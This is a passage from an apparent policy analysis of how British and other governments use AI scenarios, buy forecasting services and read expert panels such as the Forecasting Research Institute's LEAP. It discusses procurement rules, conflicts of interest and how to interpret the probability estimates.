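Officials should treat the scores as rough. The 2026 report gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex. Augmented Growth gets a 5 for cooperation in the text and about a 4 in the description of its chart. Officials also cannot compare scores directly between the two sets. Open Frontier has a 1 for capability where its predecessor had a 3, but even a 1 in the 2026 set means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026.

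The report describes five of the 15,625 (5⁶) combinations that six five-point scales allow. The Government Office for Science states that it used the same methodology as before, but doesn't describe a new shortlist or vote. Four of the five scenarios closely resemble earlier ones, so the 2023 vote still seems to have shaped the set.

Staff from GO-Science, the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced AI models) wrote the 2026 scenarios together. Thirteen departments and agencies joined the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Sixteen outside experts reviewed the work or gave advice, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle. The acknowledgements include the experts' employers but no information about whether any had a record of accurate forecasts.

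### How the health department used them

GO-Science recommends three exercises. Officials can work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, test a policy against all five scenarios, or ask what an unexpected shock would do to their plans. It reports that departments have used the first set of scenarios widely, but gives only one detailed example, which staff at the Department of Health and Social Care supplied.

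The health department wanted to find weak points in its existing strategies and identify actions that would make sense in several futures. It assumed from the start that AI would be highly capable. In its view, the questions for health and social care were how the country would use and govern advanced AI and whether British organisations would gain from it.

The department then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties. For access, it asked whether the health system had the equipment and skills to use AI on a large scale. For security, it asked whether rules could manage the risks without making the country less competitive. The adoption question was whether using AI would build British expertise or tie the system to one supplier's products. Under global cooperation, the department asked whether the UK would build its own AI or buy it, and how much say the country would have over international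 standards.

The department kept the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It looked at how each would affect the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. The department's staff then revised the scenarios based on interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether the scenarios were believable and complete.

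Officials in a large department put real work into the scenarios, which is good evidence that they reached people inside government. The published account does not name a policy or budget that changed, so we can't tell whether the scenarios had any influence. The later discussion of influence covers whether British policy reports cite panel forecasts.

The choice of scenarios is a weakness. Both of the scenarios the department dropped involve slow progress. In one of them, Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A health ministry would want to plan for that, because a hospital system that had spent heavily on AI could be left with tools that patients won't accept. The department made its choice because advanced AI would put more pressure on the system. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the exercise couldn't show what would happen to the department's plans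 if AI fell short of expectations.

### Can officials plan without probabilities?

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of each scenario is "outside the scope" of its report. The closest it comes to an explanation is its general case for using scenarios. It argues that under deep uncertainty, people know neither what will happen nor the full range of things that could. It distinguishes this from risk and concludes that uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

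Economists have long distinguished risk, which can be calculated, from uncertainty, which can't. A casino can calculate its risk from the number of slots on a roulette wheel. Forecasters of the 2030 labour market have no such known odds, and no earlier arrivals of advanced AI from which to estimate them.

Putting a percentage on each scenario would also be difficult in practice. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so the five percentages would not have to add up to 100. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test possible actions against them. In the first report, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it doesn't expect any of the scenarios to happen exactly as written.

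But these obstacles come from how GO-Science designed the scenarios, and officials could avoid them by asking narrower questions. Each of the five scenarios has one of three levels of AI capability in 2030: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. A panel could estimate the probability of each level without accepting the rest of any scenario. Turning the levels into questions that can be scored would take more work.

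The broader claim about deep uncertainty mixes several points. Calculating a probability doesn't resolve uncertainty, since a 60% chance of large job losses leaves a 40% chance that they won't happen. But officials don't ask forecasters to remove the uncertainty. Officials can use a probability to judge how much uncertainty there is when they decide how much to spend.

The claim about data is harder to defend, because GO-Science changed its own scenarios when new data made one of them look less probable. It cites figures from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. The AI Disappoints scenario became Slow Burn because, the team writes, AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

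The report contains several judgments about likelihood. The team writes that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and expects the market for the most advanced models to remain highly concentrated. The report also includes an exercise on shocks, meant for low-probability, high-impact events. Officials judge whether a shock would make some scenarios more or less likely, but they have no starting estimate of how likely each scenario is.

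A more basic objection is that officials give weight to different futures whenever they choose between costly options. Suppose a £1 billion retraining programme would prevent £10 billion of harm if AI replaced large numbers of office workers, and would otherwise be wasted. On average, the programme is worth buying if the chance of those job losses is above 10%, because 10% of £10 billion is £1 billion. A minister who cares about average cost is therefore acting as if the chance is above 10% when they fund the programme and below 10% when they refuse.

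Defenders of scenarios can reply that ministers don't have to go by the average and could instead choose the option they would regret least if they turned out to be wrong. If the minister pays and the jobs survive, £1 billion is wasted. If the minister refuses and the jobs disappear, the country is £9 billion worse off than it could have been. Paying has the smaller maximum regret, and the minister can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

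However, following this rule means paying for a programme that costs C and prevents harm H whenever H − C is greater than C, which is when H is more than twice C. This is the same as giving the job losses a 50% chance and choosing by the average outcome. An official who thinks the true chance is 5% would overspend on many programmes by following the rule.

The result also depends on which scenarios are on the list, because leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. The health department gave slow AI progress a weight of zero when it dropped two of the five scenarios. It may have been right, but it never had to state how sure it was, so nobody can check its confidence against the outcome in 2030.

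Real ministers also care about fairness, public opinion and avoiding disasters, so we can't infer an exact probability from their choices. Still, the objection mostly holds when the options are expensive and work well only in some futures.

Officials can adopt a policy without estimating any probabilities if it is cheap and helps in every scenario. The first GO-Science report identified AI skills, action against bias and international collaboration as policies of this kind. Scenarios can also reveal problems that no forecaster would have been asked about. For example, a panel asked only about unemployment would miss a possibility raised in Transformation Economy, that AI makes British companies far more productive while weak consumer spending and payments to foreign AI firms cancel out most of the expected growth.

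Any panel's numbers for 2030 are also open to doubt, since nobody has yet scored forecasts of that kind, but a rough range may be enough. If the retraining programme is worthwhile above 10%, and every serious estimate lies between 20% and 60%, the minister can decide without knowing which estimate is right.

At least one British department has tried to use forecasting and foresight together, though not for AI. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the company ForgeFront studied biological threats for Defra, the environment ministry, under a £49,500 contract (Defra, 2024). The contract covered typical ways the threats could develop, thresholds at which officials should act, and a test of how decision-makers respond to superforecasting.

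### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the 2026 scenarios, mostly publishes measurements of what AI can already do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

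AISI told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, repeated the point. But anyone who reads that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every eight months will naturally extrapolate. If models could handle one-hour tasks in mid-2025, the same trend would take them to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 hours, a year later. With a doubling time of four months, they would reach eight hours.

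The faster trend proved more accurate. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling rate on its cybersecurity tasks had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. An official who had planned around a doubling time of eight months would have underestimated the pace of progress. A forecaster could at least have estimated the probability that the trend would speed up.

In October 2025 AISI also published *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, based on interviews with experts about the barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive labour. The accompanying paper, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, identified four main limits as of September 2025: weak performance on some kinds of task, unreliability, poor adaptability and few original insights. Officials can track these limits, and GO-Science used the paper as evidence for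 its 2026 scenarios.

The work came from AISI's Strategic Awareness team. According to AISI's job advert *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the team tracks warning signs, does "deep dives" on important uncertainties and writes briefings for senior decision-makers. Recruits might use forecasting methods, and the advert lists forecasting among the skills it counts as deep expertise. GO-Science cites one of the team's deep dives, a July 2025 study of AI that automates AI research, so at least some of this work reaches other parts of government. AISI may well give ministers probabilities in private.

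There is less public evidence that AISI has commissioned forecasts from outside. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of AI research. Such interviews can explain why experts disagree, but they don't produce a combined probability that someone can later check against the outcome.

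The closest thing to a commissioned forecast came from AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A notice from DSIT (2024) records a £66,201 contract with Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, for "Assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". The work ran for less than three months, from January to March 2024. The notice doesn't mention AISI or describe the forecasting method, and DSIT does not seem to have published the results.

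The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that three departments now share its responsibilities and that AI policy was moving closer to the centre of government. No public source seems to confirm which department now houses AISI, though that shift might suggest a home near the prime minister, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, has also served as AISI's chief technology officer.

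## Buying forecasts from Good Judgment, Metaculus and other suppliers

A government without its own forecasting platform can buy forecasts from an outside organisation. The best-known suppliers are Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA tournament, and Metaculus, which has run a public forecasting site since 2016. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting is smaller and works with British officials. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs panels on AI, but mainly for research. Most government purchases whose subject is public have covered disease, geopolitics or trade rather than AI.

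### What a public body can buy

An agency can commission a private panel from Good Judgment, where superforecasters from a network of nearly 200 answer the agency's questions and explain their reasoning. Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* also lists workshops and an online course for people who want to make their own forecasts, and a subscription called FutureFirst that provides daily updates on all the company's forecasts.

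Foreign governments can read the questions on INFER, but not those put to a private panel. But the panel's forecasters see its questions, and most of them presumably have no security clearance, so officials still have to be careful about what they ask.

An agency that wants a larger crowd can put its questions to the public on Good Judgment's open site. The company's *Who are the Superforecasters?* explains that staff help write the questions, post them on a page with the client's branding and provide a dashboard for following the forecasts. *Good Judgment's 2024 in Review* reports that clients and subscribers posed 151 questions to the superforecasters that year, out of 1,132 live across the company's private and public sites.

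Good Judgment recruits new superforecasters from its open site every autumn. Bayesian, a pseudonymous forecaster, quotes the rules in *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?* Candidates must have answered at least 100 questions, over any number of years. Good Judgment looks most closely at their average accuracy, but also considers the quality of their comments and how well they work with others. Those it picks serve three months' probation.

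These rules favour people with the patience to answer 100 questions, and someone can pass by forecasting elections and interest rates well. An agency with a question about AI should therefore ask how the proposed forecasters have scored on AI questions.

Agencies that trust their own experts could use a superforecaster as a critic instead. Malcolm Murray, who runs Delphi studies of AI risk, brought one into a session to challenge specialists in cyber and biological threats, as he recalls in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*.

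Metaculus sells similar services. Clients can hire its Pro Forecasters, who provide probabilities with written reasons. Its staff first help the client break a broad worry into questions, and Metaculus has worked with RAND on a method for doing this. An organisation can also run a private copy of Metaculus for its employees, which tracks who forecasts well.

The third option is a public tournament, in which Metaculus divides a prize pool among participants according to how much and how accurately they forecast. This is a better incentive than INFER's prize draw, which did not depend on accuracy. A prize can also attract many participants. Metaculus (2025) reports that more than 17,000 people registered for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, over ten times the previous year's number.

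Forecasters competing in a tournament have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves. Philipp Schoenegger, whom Metaculus invited to join its professionals after noticing his forecasts on the public site, describes this problem in FAS's *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. He says forecasters on the professional team instead have an incentive to share information and write out their reasoning. If an agency mostly wants to understand why something might happen, I expect a small paid panel to serve it better than a big tournament.

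The Swift Centre runs workshops and small forecasting projects. It also provided forecasts on five AI topics, including autonomous weapons and effects on jobs, for a policy-writing competition described in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*. None of the three suppliers seems to publish a standard price for a custom panel or the rates it pays its professional forecasters.

### What governments have bought

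The table draws on procurement notices, suppliers' own accounts and press reports, and lists work on AI first. It leaves out the standing American and British platforms. Some entries are joint projects in which the government may not have paid anything.

| Government body | Supplier or partner | Type of work | Subject | Value and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK technology ministry (DSIT) | Rethink Priorities | Forecasting | AI | £66,201, 2024 |
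| Canada's Privy Council Office | Centre for International Governance Innovation | Scenarios | AI | Not public, 2025 |
| UK environment ministry (Defra) | ForgeFront | Forecasting and foresight | Biological threats | £49,500, 2024–25 |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Metaculus | Forecasting | Respiratory disease | Not public |
| US Defense Department | RANE | "Geopolitical forecasting" | Geopolitics | $69,185, 2021 |
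| US Defense Department | Not named | Forecast subscription | Geopolitics | $72,000, 2025 |
| DSIT | ForgeFront and one other | Futures study | Supply chains | £41,600, 2025 |
| GO-Science | Not named | Scenarios | Technology in general | Up to £20,000, 2026 |
| Czech government agencies | Cultivate Labs | Forecasting tournaments | Not reported | By 2021 |
| An unnamed European government | Cultivate Labs | Classified forecasting platform | Not reported | By 2021 |
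| Dutch government | Sibylink | Forecasting tournaments | Not reported | By 2021 |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | Sibylink | Forecasting tournaments | Not reported | By 2021 |
| UK Cabinet Office, Treasury and DSIT | Swift Centre | Workshops and small projects | Not reported | By 2026 |

Only one of these is clearly a purchase of AI forecasts, and it didn't go to any of the three main suppliers. DSIT gave the contract to Rethink Priorities without competition, then extended the work and raised the contract's value by half, from £44,134. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks ('evals') to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024) records that the ministry paid the same group more than twice as much, £155,012, to write tests of what AI systems can currently do.

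Good Judgment's clearest link to a British contract is through ForgeFront, its UK partner. While ForgeFront was working for Defra, Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, spoke at a Defra briefing about using superforecasting for biological security. Good Judgment very probably supplied the forecasters, though Defra's notice names only ForgeFront.

Neither American contract shows that the Pentagon received anything it could score, because companies often call written analysis "forecasting" even when it contains no probabilities. SAM Daily's *Geopolitical Forecasting Support Services* (2021) reports that the Pentagon's purchasing office awarded the 2021 contract to RANE, a risk intelligence company. GovContractFinder's *Geopolitical Forecasts Database Subscription* (2025) does not name the winner of the later subscription.

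The other European examples come from The Economist, which reported in 2021 that several Czech agencies were taking part in public tournaments on Cultivate Labs' software. It also reported that Regina Joseph of the consultancy Sibylink had run tournaments for the Dutch government and the OSCE. Any of these tournaments may have included questions about AI.

The two remaining British contracts were for futures work, a broad term for studying trends and possible developments. One was for a supply-chain study, listed on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025). The other was for scenarios to help policy teams recognise when the government should step in early on a new technology (Contracts Finder, 2026). Neither notice mentions a forecasting panel.

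Every price in the table is below £70,000. Charitable funders gave INFER and its successor $11.4 million, enough for more than 100 contracts the size of DSIT's with Rethink Priorities. A standing platform builds up a record that a three-month project can't, but a ministry could test whether forecasts are useful by commissioning several projects for very little money.

### Canada's AI scenarios

The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, chose scenarios over forecasts. On 26 March 2025 it held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

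The workshop's background paper, adapted for publication as *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), began with three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier. The organisers used these to build five scenarios for 2030. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced but has not reached human-level ability across the board, and society has become vulnerable to its failures and misuse. The other three involve superintelligence, controlled by rival powers in one, by a single power in another, and by nobody in the last.

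The organisers picked these scenarios to draw attention to neglected security risks, regardless of how likely they were. That makes sense for a workshop on national security, but because three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence by 2030, an official could easily conclude that the chance is about 60%. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely and write that superintelligence might be only a year or two away, but they give no probabilities.

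The report recommends that governments start preparing immediately. Before the workshop, a small panel could have estimated the chance of superintelligence by 2030, and the officials could then have spent the day discussing what to do about it.

### Why purchases stall

A founder of Cultivate Labs, who has sold forecasting software to governments and companies for 20 years, says access and contracts hinder sales to government more than price does. The people who control budgets in Washington are hard to meet, so a supplier needs former senior officials on its staff to make introductions. If an agency agrees to buy, the paperwork takes months. Sometimes the sale is impossible because the agency has no suitable contract vehicle (an existing agreement through which it can place an order).

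Britain's main framework for buying this kind of work is GO-Science's *Futures Procurement Framework*, which has 35 approved suppliers. They include ForgeFront and RAND Europe, but not Good Judgment, Metaculus, the Swift Centre or Rethink Priorities. A department that wanted to use the framework to hire Good Judgment's forecasters would therefore have to go through ForgeFront.

For work costing up to £50,000, a department can choose a supplier directly. GO-Science's *PS22410 Futures Framework Buyers Guide* recommends contacting at least three suppliers first. Above that limit, the department must write a specification, invite all 35 suppliers to bid, allow at least ten days and score every bid. Quality must count for 60% to 95% of the score and price for the rest.

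The rules for competitions also ban brand names unless there is no other way to describe the service, in which case the official must add "or equivalent". Good Judgment uses "Superforecaster" as a trademark, so an official would have to describe the forecasting record the department wants. This is useful because any supplier could then show that its forecasters meet the standard.

Defra's contract was £500 below the framework's limit for direct purchases, but Defra recorded it as a separate single-supplier purchase. DSIT spent more than £50,000 on AI forecasts without a competition by buying outside the framework. The work began on 8 January 2024, a week after the award, so a determined department can buy quickly, at least once it has agreed on what it wants.

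The framework was due to end in June 2026 unless GO-Science used an option to extend it for a year. DSIT's *Futures Procurement Framework*, a tender notice still in the abolished ministry's name, gave suppliers until 28 September to bid for a place on the replacement framework. The planned value is £9 million over six years, according to DSIT's *New Futures Procurement Framework* (2026). Tussell, which tracks public contracts, has identified 13 orders under an earlier version, worth £778,000 in total, or about £60,000 each. Spending would be much higher if departments used the full £9 million, but the money covers all kinds of futures work, and forecasting panels may get little of it.

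Procurement delays are especially hard on small suppliers. The former Treasury official who reported the closure of Britain's internal forecasting market had earlier tried to sell training in predictive reasoning. The Bank of England and the team that trains the country's 50,000 policy officials were both interested, but he could not find the money to keep going for the six months he expected their procurement to take. He now runs the Swift Centre, so he has a stake in the subject, but a small firm could plausibly lose a willing customer this way.

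Contracts can also end early. Cultivate's founder says that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, and that none of the company's more than 150 clients left because of bad software or inaccurate forecasts. A seller would prefer this explanation, but American officials gave similar reasons for the failure of their own prediction market.

### Who else pays, and what a buyer can ask

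Suppliers have so few government customers that they depend on other funding. Good Judgment sells mainly on commercial terms, to businesses as well as public bodies. Metaculus and INFER have received grants from Open Philanthropy, which wants to reduce AI risk. The Swift Centre has also used research funding, including for a study of why organisations don't take up forecasting.

A funder can affect what officials read without interfering with any forecast. It can pay for questions about AI catastrophes while nobody asks whether a hospital will still be able to afford its AI software in three years. Its grants may also attract forecasters who already share its concerns. Scoring provides some protection, since forecasters whose views distort their forecasts will do badly on questions that settle soon. It provides very little on a question about 2040, because nobody can check the answer until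 long after the supplier has been paid.

Suppliers can also have ties to the AI industry. Metaculus offers custom evaluations of language models and tournaments for forecasting bots, which AI developers might want to buy. The Swift Centre has worked with leading AI companies. If an agency asks either supplier how likely a strict new AI law is to pass, or what effects the law would have, some of the supplier's other customers could have a stake in the answer.

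The same problem arises with individuals. Murray finished in the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters and helps lead the International AI Safety Report. He is also research lead at SaferAI, which gives policy recommendations and risk management tools to governments and AI companies. An agency would want someone with his background on a panel about AI risk, but it would also want to know about his job at SaferAI. Excluding everyone with a professional interest in AI would remove most of the people who understand it.

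Disclosure is more practical. Before signing, a buyer can ask the supplier to name its main funders and AI-industry clients, and to disclose its forecasters' relevant jobs, grants and investments. The buyer can insist on approving the final questions. It can also ask for the supplier's scores on every AI question that has closed, because almost any supplier could look good by showing only its successes.

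The buyer should also get each forecast separately, with names removed but conflicts of interest marked. Suppose 20 people give an average probability of 30% that an AI system will cause a major cyberattack within two years. If four of them work for organisations that sell AI safety services, and those four average 70%, the other 16 average only 20%. The four may be right, since they may know more. But if a planned defence programme is worth its cost only when the risk is above 25%, officials need to know that the average exceeds 25% only because of those four forecasts.

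## The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels on AI

Officials can also read forecasts that others have paid for. The main publisher of such forecasts on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded. Its results are free, so a department can use them without a contract or tender. But officials don't choose the questions, and they have to work out for themselves what a published figure means for their decision.

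### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) estimated the chance of disasters that could kill much of humanity, including disasters from AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

The experts and superforecasters first forecast alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and of superforecasters, before joining mixed teams in which the two groups tried to persuade each other. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy because they could not wait until 2100 to score the most important forecasts.

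After months of debate, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risks of AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. The two groups did about equally well on the short-term questions that had settled by mid-2025, so officials can't use accuracy to choose between them.

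Estimates of very unlikely events also depend heavily on wording. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, cites an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

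### Who is on LEAP

The institute's main source of AI forecasts is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began surveying members in June 2025, published its first results that November and plans to continue the surveys monthly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team sought the prominent people policymakers would be most likely to consult anyway, and so looked for highly cited computer scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers.

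| Group | Members at launch | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of RAND, Brookings, AI Now and other organisations |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Mostly people from the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament |
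| General public | 1,400 | Mostly active participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US population |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. The institute chose them by reputation, a practice that Dardaman and Gupta criticised in AI policymaking. But these experts have to give numerical forecasts every month, so by 2028 anyone will be able to see how accurate each of them was.

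More than a third of the experts work in policy, but there is little sign in the first three surveys that they pull the results in one direction. The researchers made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers disagreed a great deal, but mostly within their own groups.

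LEAP's funders, Open Philanthropy and a donor named Craig Falls, could matter more because they may influence which questions the panel is asked, as with commercial suppliers.

### How to read a LEAP forecast

On most questions, each panellist gives three numbers. The middle number is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below her low number and a 25% chance that it will be above her high number. The headline forecast is the median of the panellists' middle numbers.

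The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The median of the experts' low estimates is 9%, and the typical expert sees a 75% chance that the share will be at least that high. A planner who wants a cautious assumption could use the lower figure.

Some of the published percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expect AI to master it by 2030. That is the share of experts whose median forecast is a score of at least 90%. The probability that experts assign to such a score could be very different. If every expert gave it a 40% chance, the share would be zero.

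The researchers also found that differences between experts account for 51% of the spread in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A health ministry that read only the median forecast would miss, for example, how much the experts disagreed about new drugs in the United States in 2040. The most optimistic quarter expected most of the sales revenue to come from drugs that AI had helped discover, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

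### The forecasts for 2030

The 18% forecast for work hours compares with an estimated 4.1% in November 2024. The public expected 10%. Panellists saw an older estimate of 2% when they answered, so some might have given a higher forecast if they had known the newer figure.

The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. This may be the most useful forecast in the set for an energy department, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024.

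These are large changes, but much smaller than leaders of AI companies were predicting. Those leaders expected AI to match or exceed people sometime between 2026 and 2029. Superforecasters were slightly more cautious than the experts.

### The error in the 23% forecast for rapid progress

The institute asked experts to assign probabilities to three scenarios for the overall speed of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms every human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The moderate scenario falls between them. In the first version of the LEAP report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% probability and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

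The institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not probabilities. Bouchard compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 16% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%, or about 23%. A second expert might also answer 23% because he is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". A third could also give that answer if she thinks rapid progress is quite likely but expects most of the panel to deny it.

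Some panellists probably missed the distinction and gave their own probability of the scenario. At least one superforecaster has said he did. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and people could easily forget the exact question by the end.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Copies of the first version, with the old wording, are still online. The corrected description is accurate, but the experts' own probabilities are still unknown because the institute didn't ask for them.

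Officials can conclude from the 23% that the experts, on average, expected most of their colleagues to judge in 2030 that progress had not been rapid, but they shouldn't use the figure in a calculation. If a programme is worth its cost only when the chance of rapid progress is above 20%, the 23% doesn't settle whether to fund it, because a typical expert's belief could easily have been 16% or 30%.

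The institute had a sensible reason to ask experts to forecast the panel's vote. People in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, and the vote provides an outcome against which to score the forecasts. But the institute could also have asked each expert for their own probability.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one assumes considerable progress, including robots in some homes that can load a dishwasher, and there was no option for a standstill. This could have led panellists to treat fast progress as normal. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. The objection looks weaker now, at least for software, because in the METR figures that GO-Science cited, AI completed 12-hour tasks about half the time by February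 2026.

The following February, the short summary left out another useful qualification. The institute had asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, and the summary called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) pointed out that the summary omitted the full report's warning that the test's many data-heavy questions and repeated attempts favour AI. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the summary did omit the warning. An official who plans to quote a LEAP figure should check the full report.

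The institute has since started using AI forecasters. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which several language models estimate the chance of catastrophes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the best models' accuracy close to that of superforecasters.

### The 2026 updates

In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This wording was better because it asked for the probability of a yes-or-no result, though that result still depends on a vote.

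The question set a high bar, requiring a commercially available system to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the published results gives a different definition, based on the best human performance, which is an unhelpful slip because the definition matters so much here.

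The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of AGI before 2100 as 80%. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median date is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' date for a 75% chance was 2065. A straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057 or 2058, about seven years later than a planner would expect from reading the median date as "even odds by 2050". This estimate is rough, because the medians for different questions need not come from the same people.

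Planning only for the 2050s would be a worse mistake, because the experts gave 2039 as their date for a 25% chance, which works out at roughly a 20% chance of AGI by then.

The same survey asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. This time, the question used tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time instead of half the time.

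| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that experts expected by the end of the year. A department that relies on LEAP for near-term planning would have to check the date of each survey as well as the forecast.

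Superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts on task length, and they put AGI slightly earlier, at 2047. They had also raised their ratings of AI's impact by more than the experts had. The institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

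In the next survey, experts returned to the subject of the 2022 tournament and estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They first assumed slow AI progress up to 2030, then rapid progress.

| Date | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 2030 forecasts are also the most likely to suffer from the difficulty of judging tiny probabilities, since few people have a firm sense of the difference between 0.08% and 0.3%.

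Forecasts of smaller disasters may be more useful for planning. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

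### The study of AI's economic effects

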